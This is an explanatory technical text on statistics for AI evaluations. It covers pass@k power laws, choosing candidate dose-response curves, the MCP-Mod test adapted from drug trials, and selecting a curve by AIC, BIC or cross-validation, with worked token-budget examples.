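When the dose is a number of attempts, probability theory gives part of the curve. Suppose an AI model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each extra attempt multiplies the probability that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so this probability falls exponentially with k. If p is one half, it is 1 in 512 after nine attempts.

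The average failure rate over many tasks can fall much more slowly with repeated attempts than the failure rate on a single task. Take a benchmark whose tasks have single-attempt success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate on the first attempt is one half, but the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). This is 1 in 10 after nine attempts and 1 in 100 after 99. For large k it is approximately a power law with exponent 1.

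Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general condition. What matters is how many tasks have a p close to zero. Suppose the density of tasks near zero is C·p^(r−1), where a small r means many very hard tasks. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then gives:

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp)·C·p^(r−1) dp ≈ C·k^(−r)·∫ e^(−u)·u^(r−1) du = C·Γ(r)·k^(−r)

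The last integral, written Γ(r), doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate is a power law in k with exponent r. The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the density near zero must have this form if the average failure rate follows a power law.

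They checked the idea on existing data from the Pythia family of language models, which had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare, fell exponentially. The negative logarithm of the average success rate across all problems followed a power law.

Other spreads of difficulty give other curves. If the AI model has at least a 0.05 chance of solving each task on each attempt, the average failure rate after k attempts is at most 0.95^k, so it falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a case in between, in which very hard tasks exist but are so rare that failure falls faster than any power law. If the model can never solve some of the tasks, the average failure rate can't fall below their share of the total.

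In practice, a floor is hard to distinguish from a very slow fall. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) examined data in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct had made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming problems. The model never solved 87 of them. Some of those may be impossible for it, while others it may have a one-in-a-million chance of solving per attempt.

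*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons not to fit a power law in the obvious way, by drawing a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes. The points for different k are not equally precise, and they are not independent because they come from the same attempts. The power law may also appear only at values of k larger than evaluators can practically test.

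Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range 0 to 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. Their forecasts matched or beat those of earlier methods in every setting they tested. Singh and Singh found a case where the approach did badly. An AI model solved 126 of 127 school-level maths problems in more than a fifth of its attempts at each, but solved the remaining one only 13 times in 10,000. The beta curve understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, probably because a smooth distribution cannot easily represent one isolated hard problem.

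All these curves assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. They don't apply to an AI agent that reads the error message from one attempt before making the next.

### Which curves to admit

Evaluators should include every shape that theory or earlier results make plausible. In Pinheiro and colleagues' method, clinical teams choose candidates based on what they know about the drug and similar compounds, and use a more varied set when they know less. An AI evaluator can use results from earlier AI models, pilot runs on separate tasks and facts about the scoring. On a multiple-choice test, for example, small AI models may score no better than guessing over a wide range of compute before improving. A simple power law, with or without a floor, cannot start flat and then steepen on ordinary axes. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025)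 reports that flat starts are frequent in scaling data, so the candidate set for such a test needs an S-shaped curve or a curve with a break.

Some statisticians would replace the list of candidates with a single flexible rising curve, such as the sigmoid Emax. Schorning and colleagues cite the argument that such a curve is close enough to the usual dose-response shapes in practice. This approach is simpler, and it may be right for an evaluation with many well-spaced doses. With few doses, though, the flexible curve can be hard to fit, and other curves that fit about equally well may give quite different estimates of the target dose.

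Evaluators should leave out any curve whose parameters the design cannot identify, meaning that very different parameter values would fit the planned data equally well. Schorning and colleagues dropped the sigmoid Emax for this reason from simulated trials with dose levels of 0, 2, 4 and 8. The curve has four parameters, so four dose levels could at best determine those parameters, with none left to check the curve's shape.

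Counting parameters is only a first check, because the results also have to fall where the curve is changing. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter S-shaped curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, both of which scored near zero on a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent. Almost any steep rise beyond the two small models would have fitted their scores equally well.

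The token-budget design has a similar weakness at the other end. Its half-way dose is about 10,900 tokens and its lowest budget is 10,000, so nearly all the results lie on the upper half of the curve and would provide little information about how the rise begins. Evaluators who suspect this from a pilot can add budgets of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. They can also simulate results from each candidate curve at the planned doses, refit the curve, and check whether the fit recovers the original parameters.

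In other cases, evaluators can estimate every curve but cannot tell which is right outside the data. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task generally determine the average failure rate only for up to n attempts, even if more tasks are added. They calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the counts from 16 attempts per task, assuming an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on competition mathematics, the highest rate in that range was more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per task, the highest and lowest rates differed by only about 3 percent.

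Evaluators should either keep the plausible curves they can estimate and accept that their forecast depends on the assumed shape, or run more attempts per task. Discarding plausible curves until one is left would hide the disagreement between them.

When evaluators average predictions across curves, near-duplicates give their shared shape extra weight. In the earlier compute example, the straight line predicted 50 percent and the S-shape 38.6, for an average of 44.3. Adding two more S-shapes with almost the same prediction would lower the average to about 41.4 without any new evidence. A plan that borrows from both fields could list the same curve twice, as a sigmoid Emax and as a logistic curve in log dose with a free floor and ceiling.

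Whether two curves count as duplicates depends on where the evaluators need an estimate. Most of Draper's curves for the Challenger data would have been duplicates at 65°F, which is within the range of the earlier flights, but not at the much colder launch temperature. If two related curves both seem worth keeping, evaluators can split a single share of the starting weight between them.

The set should also contain one flexible fallback in case the true shape is unexpected. A free value at each dose works well when there are only a few doses. For an input with many values, such as task length, a spline (a smooth curve built from short pieces) can be used instead. The extra parameters make estimates noisier, and in simulations by Schorning and colleagues, adding free values made most selection methods less accurate. The fallback still seems worth including when a pilot has produced a strange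 shape or the AI model is of a new kind. It offers no protection in extrapolation, because free values don't determine the curve beyond the last dose tested. A power law with enough breaks can follow any smooth curve within the data, but its path beyond the data depends on the last segment and on the assumption that there are no further breaks.

### Starting values, bounds and failed fits

Software fits most of these curves by starting from a guess at the parameters and adjusting them until the fit stops improving. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so the plan has to specify the starting values. Ho and colleagues published theirs, along with the search algorithm and the strength of the penalty on extreme values. They also had to fix the scale of their measurements. Their curve depends on the gap between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding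 the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. They therefore set one benchmark's difficulty to zero and, for a similar reason, its slope to 1.

Bounds keep the search away from impossible values. In their curves of score against the amount of help an AI model receives, van Adrichem and colleagues required the floor and ceiling to lie between 0 and 1, with the floor no higher than the ceiling. For the token-budget evaluation, the candidate set might look like this, with d in tokens and the baseline set to zero where the formula has none:

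| Curve | Formula | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | e + s·log₁₀ d | s at least 0 |
| Quick rise, then level | g·d / (m + d) | g from 0 to 100 percent; m from 1,000 to 10 million |
| S-shape with a ceiling | g·d^b / (m^b + d^b) | The same for g and m; b from 0.5 to 5 |
| Fallback | A free value at each budget, joined by straight lines in log₁₀ d | Each value from 0 to 100 percent |

The plan could start the search with g at the highest observed success rate, m at 100,000 and b at 1. If the search fails, the evaluators try a fixed list of other starting values. If those fail too, they drop the curve without replacing it, divide its weight among the others and report the change. They should also report any parameter that ends up on its bound, because the bound has then partly determined the result.

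Sometimes the fit succeeds but gives no usable estimate. When a curve put the target dose outside the tested range, Schorning and colleagues left it out of the average and reweighted the rest, provided the remaining curves held more than 20 percent of the weight. Otherwise they excluded that simulated trial. This is workable in a simulation but could mislead in a real evaluation. A curve that levels off at 24 percent implies that no token budget will get the AI model to 25 percent, and leaving it out makes the target look more attainable than the results suggest. A safer rule is to record "not reached within a million tokens" as a possible answer and report the total weight of the curves that give it.

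## Testing for an effect when its shape is unknown

A token budget may have no effect on an AI model's success. Evaluators can't discover this by only fitting the curves in their candidate set, because software will find a best-fitting rise or fall even when the results are just noise around a flat line. They need a test. Model uncertainty affects the test too, because one designed for a steady rise can miss an effect that comes early and then stops.

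In 2005 the statisticians Frank Bretz, José Pinheiro and Michael Branson published MCP-Mod (short for "multiple comparison procedure" and "modelling"), a method for this problem in drug trials. Before the trial, researchers write down several plausible shapes for the dose-response curve. They use all of these shapes to test whether dose has an effect, and fit curves only if the test detects an effect. MCP-Mod is not an established method in AI evaluation, but an invented example shows how it could work with token budgets.

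### From guessed shapes to one test

Suppose evaluators choose five budgets from 10,000 to a million tokens, each about three times the one before, and code them 0 to 4. They have 250 tasks and assign 50 at random to each budget. The AI model's success rates turn out to be 30, 44, 47, 49 and 50 percent. (The third and fourth rates each include one task that earned half marks.)

Before the runs, the evaluators guessed two possible shapes, a steady rise across the five codes and an early plateau. For the plateau, they used the Emax shape d/(m + d) with m set to 0.5. They didn't have to guess the baseline or the size of the effect, because the test depends only on the shape.

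The evaluators turn each shape into a contrast, which is a set of weights that add up to zero. They multiply the success rate at each budget by its weight and add the results. If the budget has no effect, this total will be zero apart from noise. The optimal contrast for a shape is the one with the best chance of detecting an effect of that shape. Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Closed MCP-Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*. When every budget has the same number of independent results, the evaluators can calculate the weights by subtracting the shape's average from each of its values, then rescaling so that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

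The steady rise has values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting their average gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and dividing by the square root of 10 gives the weights. The early plateau has values 0, 0.667, 0.800, 0.857 and 0.889, with an average of 0.643.

| Budget code | Success rate | Steady-rise weight | Early-plateau weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.632 | −0.870 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.316 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.213 |
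| 3 | 0.49 | 0.316 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.632 | 0.334 |
| **Weighted total** | | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| **Test statistic** | | 2.03 | 2.32 |

The evaluators get each test statistic by dividing a total by its standard error, which measures how much the total would vary through noise. The overall success rate is 44 percent, so if the budget has no effect, each rate has a variance of 0.44 × 0.56 / 50, or about 0.0049, and a standard error of 0.070. Both totals have the same standard error as a single rate because the squared weights in each total add up to 1.

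MCP-Mod compares the larger statistic, here 2.32, with a critical value. For a single test that looks only for a rise and has a 5 percent false-positive rate, the critical value is 1.645. Taking the larger of two statistics makes a false positive more likely, so the critical value has to be higher. It would be 1.955 if the two tests were independent, but they are correlated because they apply similar weights to the same results. Multiplying the weights in each row and adding the products gives a correlation of 0.84, which lowers the critical value to about 1.83. The statistic of 2.32 is well above this, and the p-value is about 0.016 after allowing for both tests.

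A common alternative is Dunnett's test, which compares every larger budget with the smallest and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Its largest statistic here would be 2.01, from comparing the largest budget with the smallest. That is below the critical value of about 2.16, so the test would miss the effect. MCP-Mod detects it because the early-plateau contrast combines evidence from all five budgets and closely resembles the results.

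The evaluators must not adjust the guessed shapes after seeing the results. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that recalculating the guesses from the data seriously inflates the false-positive rate. In the extreme case, if the evaluators chose a shape that matched the five observed rates exactly and compared its statistic with 1.645, they would find an effect about 61 percent of the time even when the budget had none.

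### What a significant result establishes

A significant result is evidence that the success rate differs between budgets. It doesn't show which shape is right, and in this example the steady rise also passes.

A large positive statistic doesn't even guarantee that a larger budget helps. Koenig and colleagues describe a drug whose lowest dose does harm while the higher doses do no better than placebo. A linear contrast gives the lowest dose a negative weight, so a bad enough result at that dose makes the statistic large and positive. The same could happen in an AI evaluation. If a model solved half the tasks at every budget except the second, where a fault reduced its score to 4 percent, the steady-rise statistic would be about 2.09. To remedy this, Koenig and colleagues allow a negative weight only for the placebo, which corresponds here to the smallest budget.

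They also extend MCP-Mod to claims about individual doses. To claim that one dose beats placebo, researchers have to reject the hypothesis of no benefit for every set of doses that includes it. In a simulated pain trial with 100 patients per group, the adjusted p-value for the middle dose was 0.031 with the extended MCP-Mod and 0.045 with a stepwise version of Dunnett's test. Both methods gave 0.35 for the lowest dose, which was too high to support a claim.

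After a significant result, researchers take the curves whose contrasts passed the test and fit them to the data, estimating every parameter instead of keeping the initial guesses. They can then select one curve or average several. Pinheiro and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data for a drug against a neurodegenerative disease. Of their four candidates, the Emax, quadratic and linear curves had significant contrasts and the exponential did not. Fitting changed the Emax curve's half-way dose from the guessed 1.11 mg to 1.19 mg. They selected this curve and used it to estimate the smallest dose with the desired effect, which was 2.13 mg. Because the data were simulated from an Emax curve, the example demonstrates the steps but is not a hard test of them.

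If no contrast passes, the procedure stops. This can easily happen even when the budget has an effect, if the evaluators ran too few tasks. An evaluator checking whether more fine-tuning data brings out a dangerous capability should therefore report an interval for the possible increase.

### Success rates and shared tasks

The original method assumed normally distributed noise with the same variance at every dose. Pinheiro and colleagues generalised it to other kinds of outcome, including success or failure. Researchers first estimate a separate value for each dose, without assuming a curve. For success rates, this value is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. They also estimate a covariance matrix, S, which gives the uncertainty in each estimate and how much the errors at different doses vary together.

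If μ̂ is the list of estimated values and c the list of weights, the statistic is

z = c′μ̂ / √(c′Sc)

Each statistic is the weighted total divided by its standard error. The optimal weights are proportional to S⁻¹(f − f̄), where f is the list of values for the guessed shape and f̄ is their average, weighted by the precision of the result at each dose. These weights give more influence to doses with more precise results. The critical value comes from the joint distribution of all the statistics, which is approximately normal in large samples.

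For the token budgets, the log-odds range from −0.85 at the smallest to 0 at the largest. The generalised statistics are about 1.97 for the steady rise and 2.29 for the early plateau, and the conclusion doesn't change. But the shapes now describe log-odds, and a straight line in log-odds is a curve in success rates, so the evaluators have to state in the plan which scale the shapes use.

Pinheiro and colleagues applied this version to a migraine trial with seven doses and a placebo. Two hours after treatment, 13 of 133 patients on placebo were free of pain, compared with 21 of 58 on the highest dose. The candidate curves were four versions of the sigmoid Emax curve and a quadratic, which they included in case the effect reversed at high doses. All five contrasts were significant. However, they chose the shapes after the trial ended, so the analysis illustrates the method and isn't confirmatory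 evidence about the drug.

In a small sample, an AI model may solve none of its tasks at the smallest budget. The estimated log-odds there are then minus infinity, and standard software may return a huge number with a huge standard error. In *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod*, Pin, Sverdlov and colleagues (2025) simulated a trial with 49 patients and found problems of this kind in 18 percent of runs when the drug had no effect. The standard test had a false-positive rate of about 3 percent, although they had set it to 10 percent. This reduced its power, the probability of detecting a real effect, to about 77 percent.

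A penalty that keeps the estimates finite, combined with a randomisation test, worked better. The test reassigns patients to doses many times using the trial's own random procedure, recalculates the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the one from the actual trial. With this combination, the false-positive rate was close to 10 percent and power was about 90 percent. With 490 patients, the standard and randomisation tests had almost the same power. The penalty and randomisation test matter most for evaluations with few tasks or with success rates near 0 or 100 percent.

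Evaluators often run the same tasks at every budget instead of dividing the tasks among the budgets. The results are then correlated, because a task that is hard at one budget tends to be hard at the others. Suppose every pair of budgets has the same correlation, ρ, and each success rate has variance v. Since the weights sum to zero and their squares sum to 1, the variance of a contrast is v(1 − ρ). Each statistic is therefore larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ) than it would be if the results were uncorrelated.

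If ρ were 0.5, running the same 50 tasks at all five budgets could raise the 2.32 to 3.28 and would require writing only a fifth as many tasks. Comparing each task with itself across budgets cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would still get 2.32 and could miss a smaller effect. In practice the correlations will differ between pairs of budgets, so evaluators should estimate the whole matrix from the tasks.

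Running each of 50 tasks six times gives 300 results per budget, but treating these as results from 300 independent tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A simple solution is to average the six runs for each task and budget before estimating the matrix.

The *MCP-Mod FAQ* says that the generalised method can handle crossover trials, in which each patient receives several doses, but not titration trials, in which a patient's next dose depends on the response to earlier ones. Raising the budget only for tasks that the AI model has failed is a kind of titration. Evaluators should make separate runs at each budget. If they instead make one million-token run per task and record when the AI model solves it, success cannot fall as the budget grows, so evaluators learn little from testing against a flat curve. The same applies to pass@k, which can't fall as the number of attempts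 rises.

### What the regulators examined

The drug companies Janssen and Novartis, whose statisticians had developed much of the method, asked European and American regulators to assess it. The European Medicines Agency approved it first, and its *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology for model-based design* (2014) accepts the method for phase II trials, the mid-sized trials in which companies look for a suitable dose. The agency judged the method efficient because it uses the data better than the usual comparisons of pairs of doses.

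The companies had submitted simulations comparing MCP-Mod with three other approaches. The agency found the simulations somewhat theoretical because they left out the designs companies most often use, and it asked for more. The new simulations covered 150 or 250 patients and five versions of the usual analysis, including some with only two active doses. Some of the five occasionally matched or slightly beat MCP-Mod, but none did well throughout. One type did well on every measure when the true curve was a straight line but was always among the worst when the true curve was Emax. MCP-Mod's consistency across curve shapes is the best argument for it, since researchers who knew the shape in advance wouldn't need it.

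The opinion requires at least three distinct doses for the test and four for fitting curves, counting placebo as a dose. The companies recommended four to seven active doses over more than a tenfold range, with three to seven candidate shapes. A dose can be any single continuous quantity whose values can be ordered and whose differences have a clear meaning. A token budget would fit that description, though the agency was considering only drugs.

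EMA also cautioned that a sample large enough to detect an effect is usually unsuitable for choosing a dose or estimating the curve. In the invented evaluation, 50 tasks per budget were enough for a significant result, but the 95% interval around each success rate still extends about 14 percentage points either way. The agency called the 5% false-positive rate arbitrary in exploratory work. Evaluators looking for a dangerous capability might reasonably accept a higher rate to reduce the risk of missing one, provided they set it beforehand. The companies themselves advised against extrapolation.

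The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the same method and judged it fit for purpose within a stated context (FDA, 2016). In *U.S. FDA Qualification of The MCP-Mod Procedure*, the agency's pharmacometrics reviewer, Rekić, examined two simulation studies from the companies and ran his own. One of the companies' studies used five dose groups of 75 patients and compared MCP-Mod with a likelihood-ratio test that assumes only that the effect never falls as the dose rises. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which each test found an effect.

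| True shape | MCP-Mod | Likelihood-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (false positives) | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Linear | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Emax | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Quadratic | 79.9 | 68.4 |
| Convex | 72.8 | 76.1 |

MCP-Mod had a clear advantage only when the effect eventually fell, as with the quadratic curve. Rekić's own simulations, with 72 patients, gave similar results. In a four-dose design, MCP-Mod and the likelihood-ratio test both had over 90 percent power for rising curves, but the likelihood-ratio test's power dropped to 68 percent for a curve that rose and then fell.

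Rekić also found that spreading the 72 patients over nine doses gave about 10 percentage points less power than concentrating them on three well-chosen doses. Researchers can choose those three well only if they already know the curve, so he still recommended exploring a wide range. Evaluators with a fixed number of runs face the same trade-off.

In *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, the agency's statistical reviewers, Alosh, Nie and Price, found the method's false-positive rate and power comparable to those of the alternatives. They cautioned that simulation results depend on the curves and parameters researchers choose. They also noted that the method gives no general guidance on choosing the doses or the number of patients at each, or on interpreting the results when every candidate curve is wrong. Neither agency ruled out other methods.

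### When no candidate resembles the truth

In the companies' simulations, MCP-Mod's power was 14 percentage points lower for the convex shape, which started slowly and rose late, than the average for the other shapes. The convex shape wasn't among MCP-Mod's candidates, but it was probably also harder to detect by any method. The likelihood-ratio test, which uses no initial guesses about shape, also had less power for it than for any other shape that kept rising. Rekić took MCP-Mod's lower power as a sign of how sensitive the method is to the initial guesses, but poor guesses may account for only the 3-point difference between the two tests.

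The result is worse if the AI model in the token-budget evaluation needs nearly a million tokens to finish many of its tasks, and its success rates are 40 percent at the first four budgets and 60 percent at the last. The steady-rise statistic is then 1.80 and the early-plateau statistic is 0.95. Both are below 1.83, so the evaluators would report no significant effect. A contrast designed for a late jump would have given 2.55.

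Each contrast picks up only part of an effect whose shape it doesn't match. Its expected statistic is the largest possible expected statistic multiplied by the correlation between the guessed and true shapes. The late jump has a correlation of 0.71 with the steady rise and 0.37 with the early plateau.

The usual remedy is to include more varied shapes. Adding the late jump to the plan would have raised the critical value to no more than about 2.12, and both the late jump and the original early-plateau result would have passed. Koenig and colleagues note that candidate shapes tend to be highly correlated, so adding more usually raises the critical value only slightly. Even seven independent tests would need a critical value of only about 2.44. Rekić advises against restricting the number of shapes, whereas the companies' limit of seven reflects a concern about efficiency. For most evaluations,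 leaving out a shape seems more dangerous than losing some efficiency.

The guesses also don't have to be precise. If the half-way point of the early plateau were 1 rather than 0.5, the correlation between the guessed and true shapes would still be 0.99. Evaluators should therefore include different kinds of curve among their candidates, such as an early rise, a late rise and a rise followed by a fall, before adding variations of one kind.

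Some statisticians would replace the contrasts. *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Dose-Response Effect using Multiple Nonlinear Regression Models* (2015) treats MCP-Mod as a simplified version of a more general test. This test lets the half-way point m vary instead of fixing it at 0.5, then compares the best-fitting curve with a flat line, using a critical value that accounts for the search. Researchers don't have to guess exact parameters, but they still have to name the families of curves. If both tests use the same short list of shapes, the gain in power should be small, according to the paper.

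*Adaptive Contrast Test for Dose-Response Studies and Modeling* (2021) also reports that MCP-Mod loses power when the true averages don't follow one of the standard curves. It proposes an adaptive contrast test, which had more power in many of the paper's simulations. Evaluators could use either alternative, provided they register it before the runs.

Tests that assume no shape offer another kind of protection. In simulations by Koenig and colleagues, their extension of MCP-Mod usually beat stepwise Dunnett comparisons when the candidate shapes included the true one, but the Dunnett comparisons performed better when they did not. The advantage of the Dunnett comparisons was larger for a curve that peaked at the middle dose than for one that rose late. Evaluators with little idea of the shape may reasonably prefer the Dunnett comparisons, at the risk of missing effects like the early plateau.

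Whichever test they choose, evaluators can use the plan to fill the gap that Alosh and colleagues identified. If no contrast passes or the fitted curves clearly don't match the results, the plan can require them to report the success rate at each budget with its interval. Any new shape the results suggest then becomes a candidate for the next evaluation.

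## Selecting one curve by a rule fixed in advance

After a test detects an effect, evaluators still have several fitted curves and may want to report only one. Choosing the closest fit usually favors curves with more parameters, because a flexible curve can follow both the pattern and the noise. Selection rules correct for this by either penalizing each parameter or scoring each curve on results not used to fit it.

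### AIC and BIC

Penalised scores start from the likelihood, which is the probability a fitted curve gives to the observed results. In the formulas below, L is the highest likelihood the curve can reach, k is its number of parameters, N is the number of observations, and the logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 log L − 2k | Which curve would best predict new results from the same design? |
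| Small-sample AIC | 2 log L − 2kN/(N − k − 1) | The same question, when there are few observations |
| BIC | 2 log L − k log N | Which curve is most probable, if one of them is true? |

Schorning and colleagues define the scores so that the highest is best. Much statistical software reverses the sign, which makes the lowest best, so the plan should state which convention it uses.

A curve fits the data used to estimate it better than it will fit new data. In large samples, log L overstates the performance of a roughly correct curve by about k, and AIC corrects for this. The overstatement is larger with few observations. For a four-parameter curve and 250 tasks, the small-sample version of AIC raises the penalty only from 8 to 8.2. For a trend through 15 AI models, like the one Ge and colleagues studied, it raises the penalty from 8 to 12.

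BIC approximates the probability that each curve is true, assuming that one of them is and that all were equally probable beforehand. In *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, Mattei (2019) writes that assuming one candidate is true is too optimistic in most applications. He prefers to interpret the result as the probability that a curve is the most useful of the candidates, and warns that a value close to 1 may only mean that the others are worse.

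### Why AIC keeps some unnecessary parameters

The ordinary Emax curve is nested in the sigmoid Emax curve because it is the special case in which the steepness, b, is 1. If the ordinary Emax curve is true, estimating b instead of fixing it at 1 only fits noise, but it still raises the likelihood a little.

In large samples, the resulting increase in 2 log L behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, which is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. AIC selects the sigmoid curve if the increase exceeds 2, which happens when the normal variable falls outside ±1.41, or 15.7 percent of the time. This probability doesn't depend on the sample size, so collecting more data doesn't remove the error. Schorning and colleagues simulated trials with up to 150,000 patients, and AIC still chose the needlessly complex curve at about this rate.

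Under BIC, the increase has to exceed log N. The chance of a wrong choice is about 2.5 percent with 150 observations and 0.06 percent with 150,000, and it approaches zero as N grows. But a high threshold makes it harder to detect a parameter that the curve needs. When Schorning and colleagues made the sigmoid curve the true one, AIC needed smaller samples than BIC to select reliably.

For many evaluations, the 15.7 percent error rate is a smaller problem than it seems, because with a large sample the fitted b will be close to 1 and the two curves will nearly coincide over the tested doses. The error matters more if the evaluators extrapolate, or if they present the extra parameter as a finding, for example by reporting that a trend bends.

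Hjort (2016), in *Post-Selection Distributions, Model Averaging, Bagging, Inference*, notes that a rule guaranteed to find the true curve given enough data will typically give much less accurate estimates in some situations. He also describes the focused information criterion (FIC), which estimates each curve's error for one quantity and selects the curve with the smallest estimated error. AIC roughly corresponds to weighting every part of the curve equally. Since a plan names a single target quantity, FIC seems well suited to it, and Hjort reports that FIC usually, but not always, does better than AIC. FIC has no known use in AI evaluation.

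### What counts as an observation

Evaluators could easily miss that BIC's penalty grows with the number of observations, even when the extra observations add no information. Suppose one study has 100 observations with a standard deviation of 10, and another has 10 observations with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Both estimate an average with a standard error of 1, so they contain the same information about it. AIC has the same penalty in both studies, but BIC's penalty per parameter is 4.6 in the larger study and 2.3 in the smaller one, so BIC can select a different curve in each.

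Schorning and colleagues checked this by raising the number of patients per dose from 1 to 50 while adding enough noise to keep the standard errors constant. The true curve was again the sigmoid one. AIC selected it about as often at every sample size except the smallest ones, whereas BIC selected it less often as the number of patients rose.

In an AI evaluation, N can be ambiguous. If the evaluators run 250 tasks six times each, N could be the 250 task averages or the 1,500 runs, and BIC's penalty per parameter would be 5.5 or 7.3. Counting tasks is usually right, for the same reason as in the test for an effect, but the plan has to define N either way.

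### The same trial under two criteria

A trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, shows why the plan has to name the criterion as well as the curves. The researchers gave patients a placebo or one of four doses of a drug, from 12.5 to 100 mg, for seven days and then measured how much air they could breathe out in one second. Schorning and colleagues reanalysed the trial with five candidate curves. They had only the published averages and standard errors, so they simulated 60 patients per group to match.

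| Curve | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.17 | **41.48** |
| Quadratic | 53.50 | 39.24 |
| Emax | **53.84** | 39.58 |
| Sigmoid Emax | 51.85 | 34.03 |
| Free values | 50.14 | 28.75 |

AIC selects the Emax curve and BIC selects the straight line. The Emax curve has one more parameter than the line and raises 2 log L by 3.67. AIC subtracts 2 for that parameter, which still favors the Emax curve, but BIC subtracts more than 5. The choice affects the advice to patients, because the line implies that 100 mg has twice the benefit of 50 mg, while an Emax curve can level off well before the top dose. An analyst who had registered only "the best-fitting curve by an information criterion" could have reported either.

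Neither AIC nor BIC is better in general. Schorning and colleagues compared them in 40 scenarios that varied the sample size, the doses and the true curve. With four candidates and no free values, AIC selected the true curve 43 percent of the time on average and BIC 34 percent. BIC tended to do either very well or very badly, because it often selected the straight line whether or not the line was adequate.

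When the candidates also included free values, AIC selected the free values too often and no longer estimated the whole curve better, though it still estimated the target dose more accurately. Evaluators should therefore choose the criterion and the candidate set together, ideally by simulating the planned evaluation. For a short list of smooth curves and a target dose, AIC looks like the better default.

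### Scoring curves on data left out of the fit

Cross-validation does not use the penalty. The evaluators leave out part of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and score its predictions for the part they left out. They repeat this until they have left out every result once. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out a single result at a time, tends to agree with AIC in large samples.

A common score is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the result. If a curve predicted an 80 percent chance of success, it scores −0.22 when the AI model succeeds and −1.61 when it fails. The quantity that evaluators would like to know is the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which is the total score a fitted curve would get on average on a new data set of the same size. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates it as

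Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where yᵢ is one result and y₋ᵢ is all the others.

To compare two curves, evaluators take the difference dᵢ between their scores on each observation and add up the differences. The standard error of that total is

√( n/(n − 1) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² )

where n is the number of observations and d̄ is the average difference. Suppose one curve beats another by an average of 0.012 per task over 250 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. Its total lead is 3.0 with a standard error of 1.9, which is weak evidence that it predicts better. Using differences helps because a task with a surprising result lowers both scores, and most of that shared effect cancels.

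This standard error is often too small. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that it is unreliable when the candidates make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that none of the candidates describes, or when there are few observations. In one simulation comparing two nearly equivalent regressions on 128 observations, the estimated lead and the true lead were negatively correlated, so the data sets that seemed to favour one regression most were often those where it predicted worst relative to the other.

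Wang and Gelman, in a 2014 paper quoted in *Survey Statistics* (2026), warn that random fluctuations can obscure the differences between candidate models when the data have several levels, such as tasks within families. They attribute this partly to yes-or-no outcomes, each of which carries little information.

### Leaving out families and recent AI models

Evaluators also have to decide which results to leave out together. *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018) explains that the choice depends on what they want to predict, and that the same issue affects AIC.

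Evaluation tasks often come in families, such as twenty variations on one spreadsheet problem. Suppose all twenty take people about an hour, and the AI model solves nearly all of them because it has seen many similar spreadsheets. A flexible curve can fit these results with a bump at one hour. If the evaluators leave out one spreadsheet task, the bump still predicts it very well because the other nineteen are in the fit. But the bump would be misleading for any other kind of one-hour task.

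If evaluators leave out a whole model family, a curve can't score better by fitting that family's peculiarities. *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2025) describes this as a way to estimate performance on new groups of the same kind, which is usually what a claim about an AI model's abilities requires. It also warns that common shortcuts that avoid repeated fits are likely to fail when a whole group is missing, so evaluators should expect to refit every curve each time they leave out a family. They should also add up the score differences within each family and calculate the standard error from the family totals.

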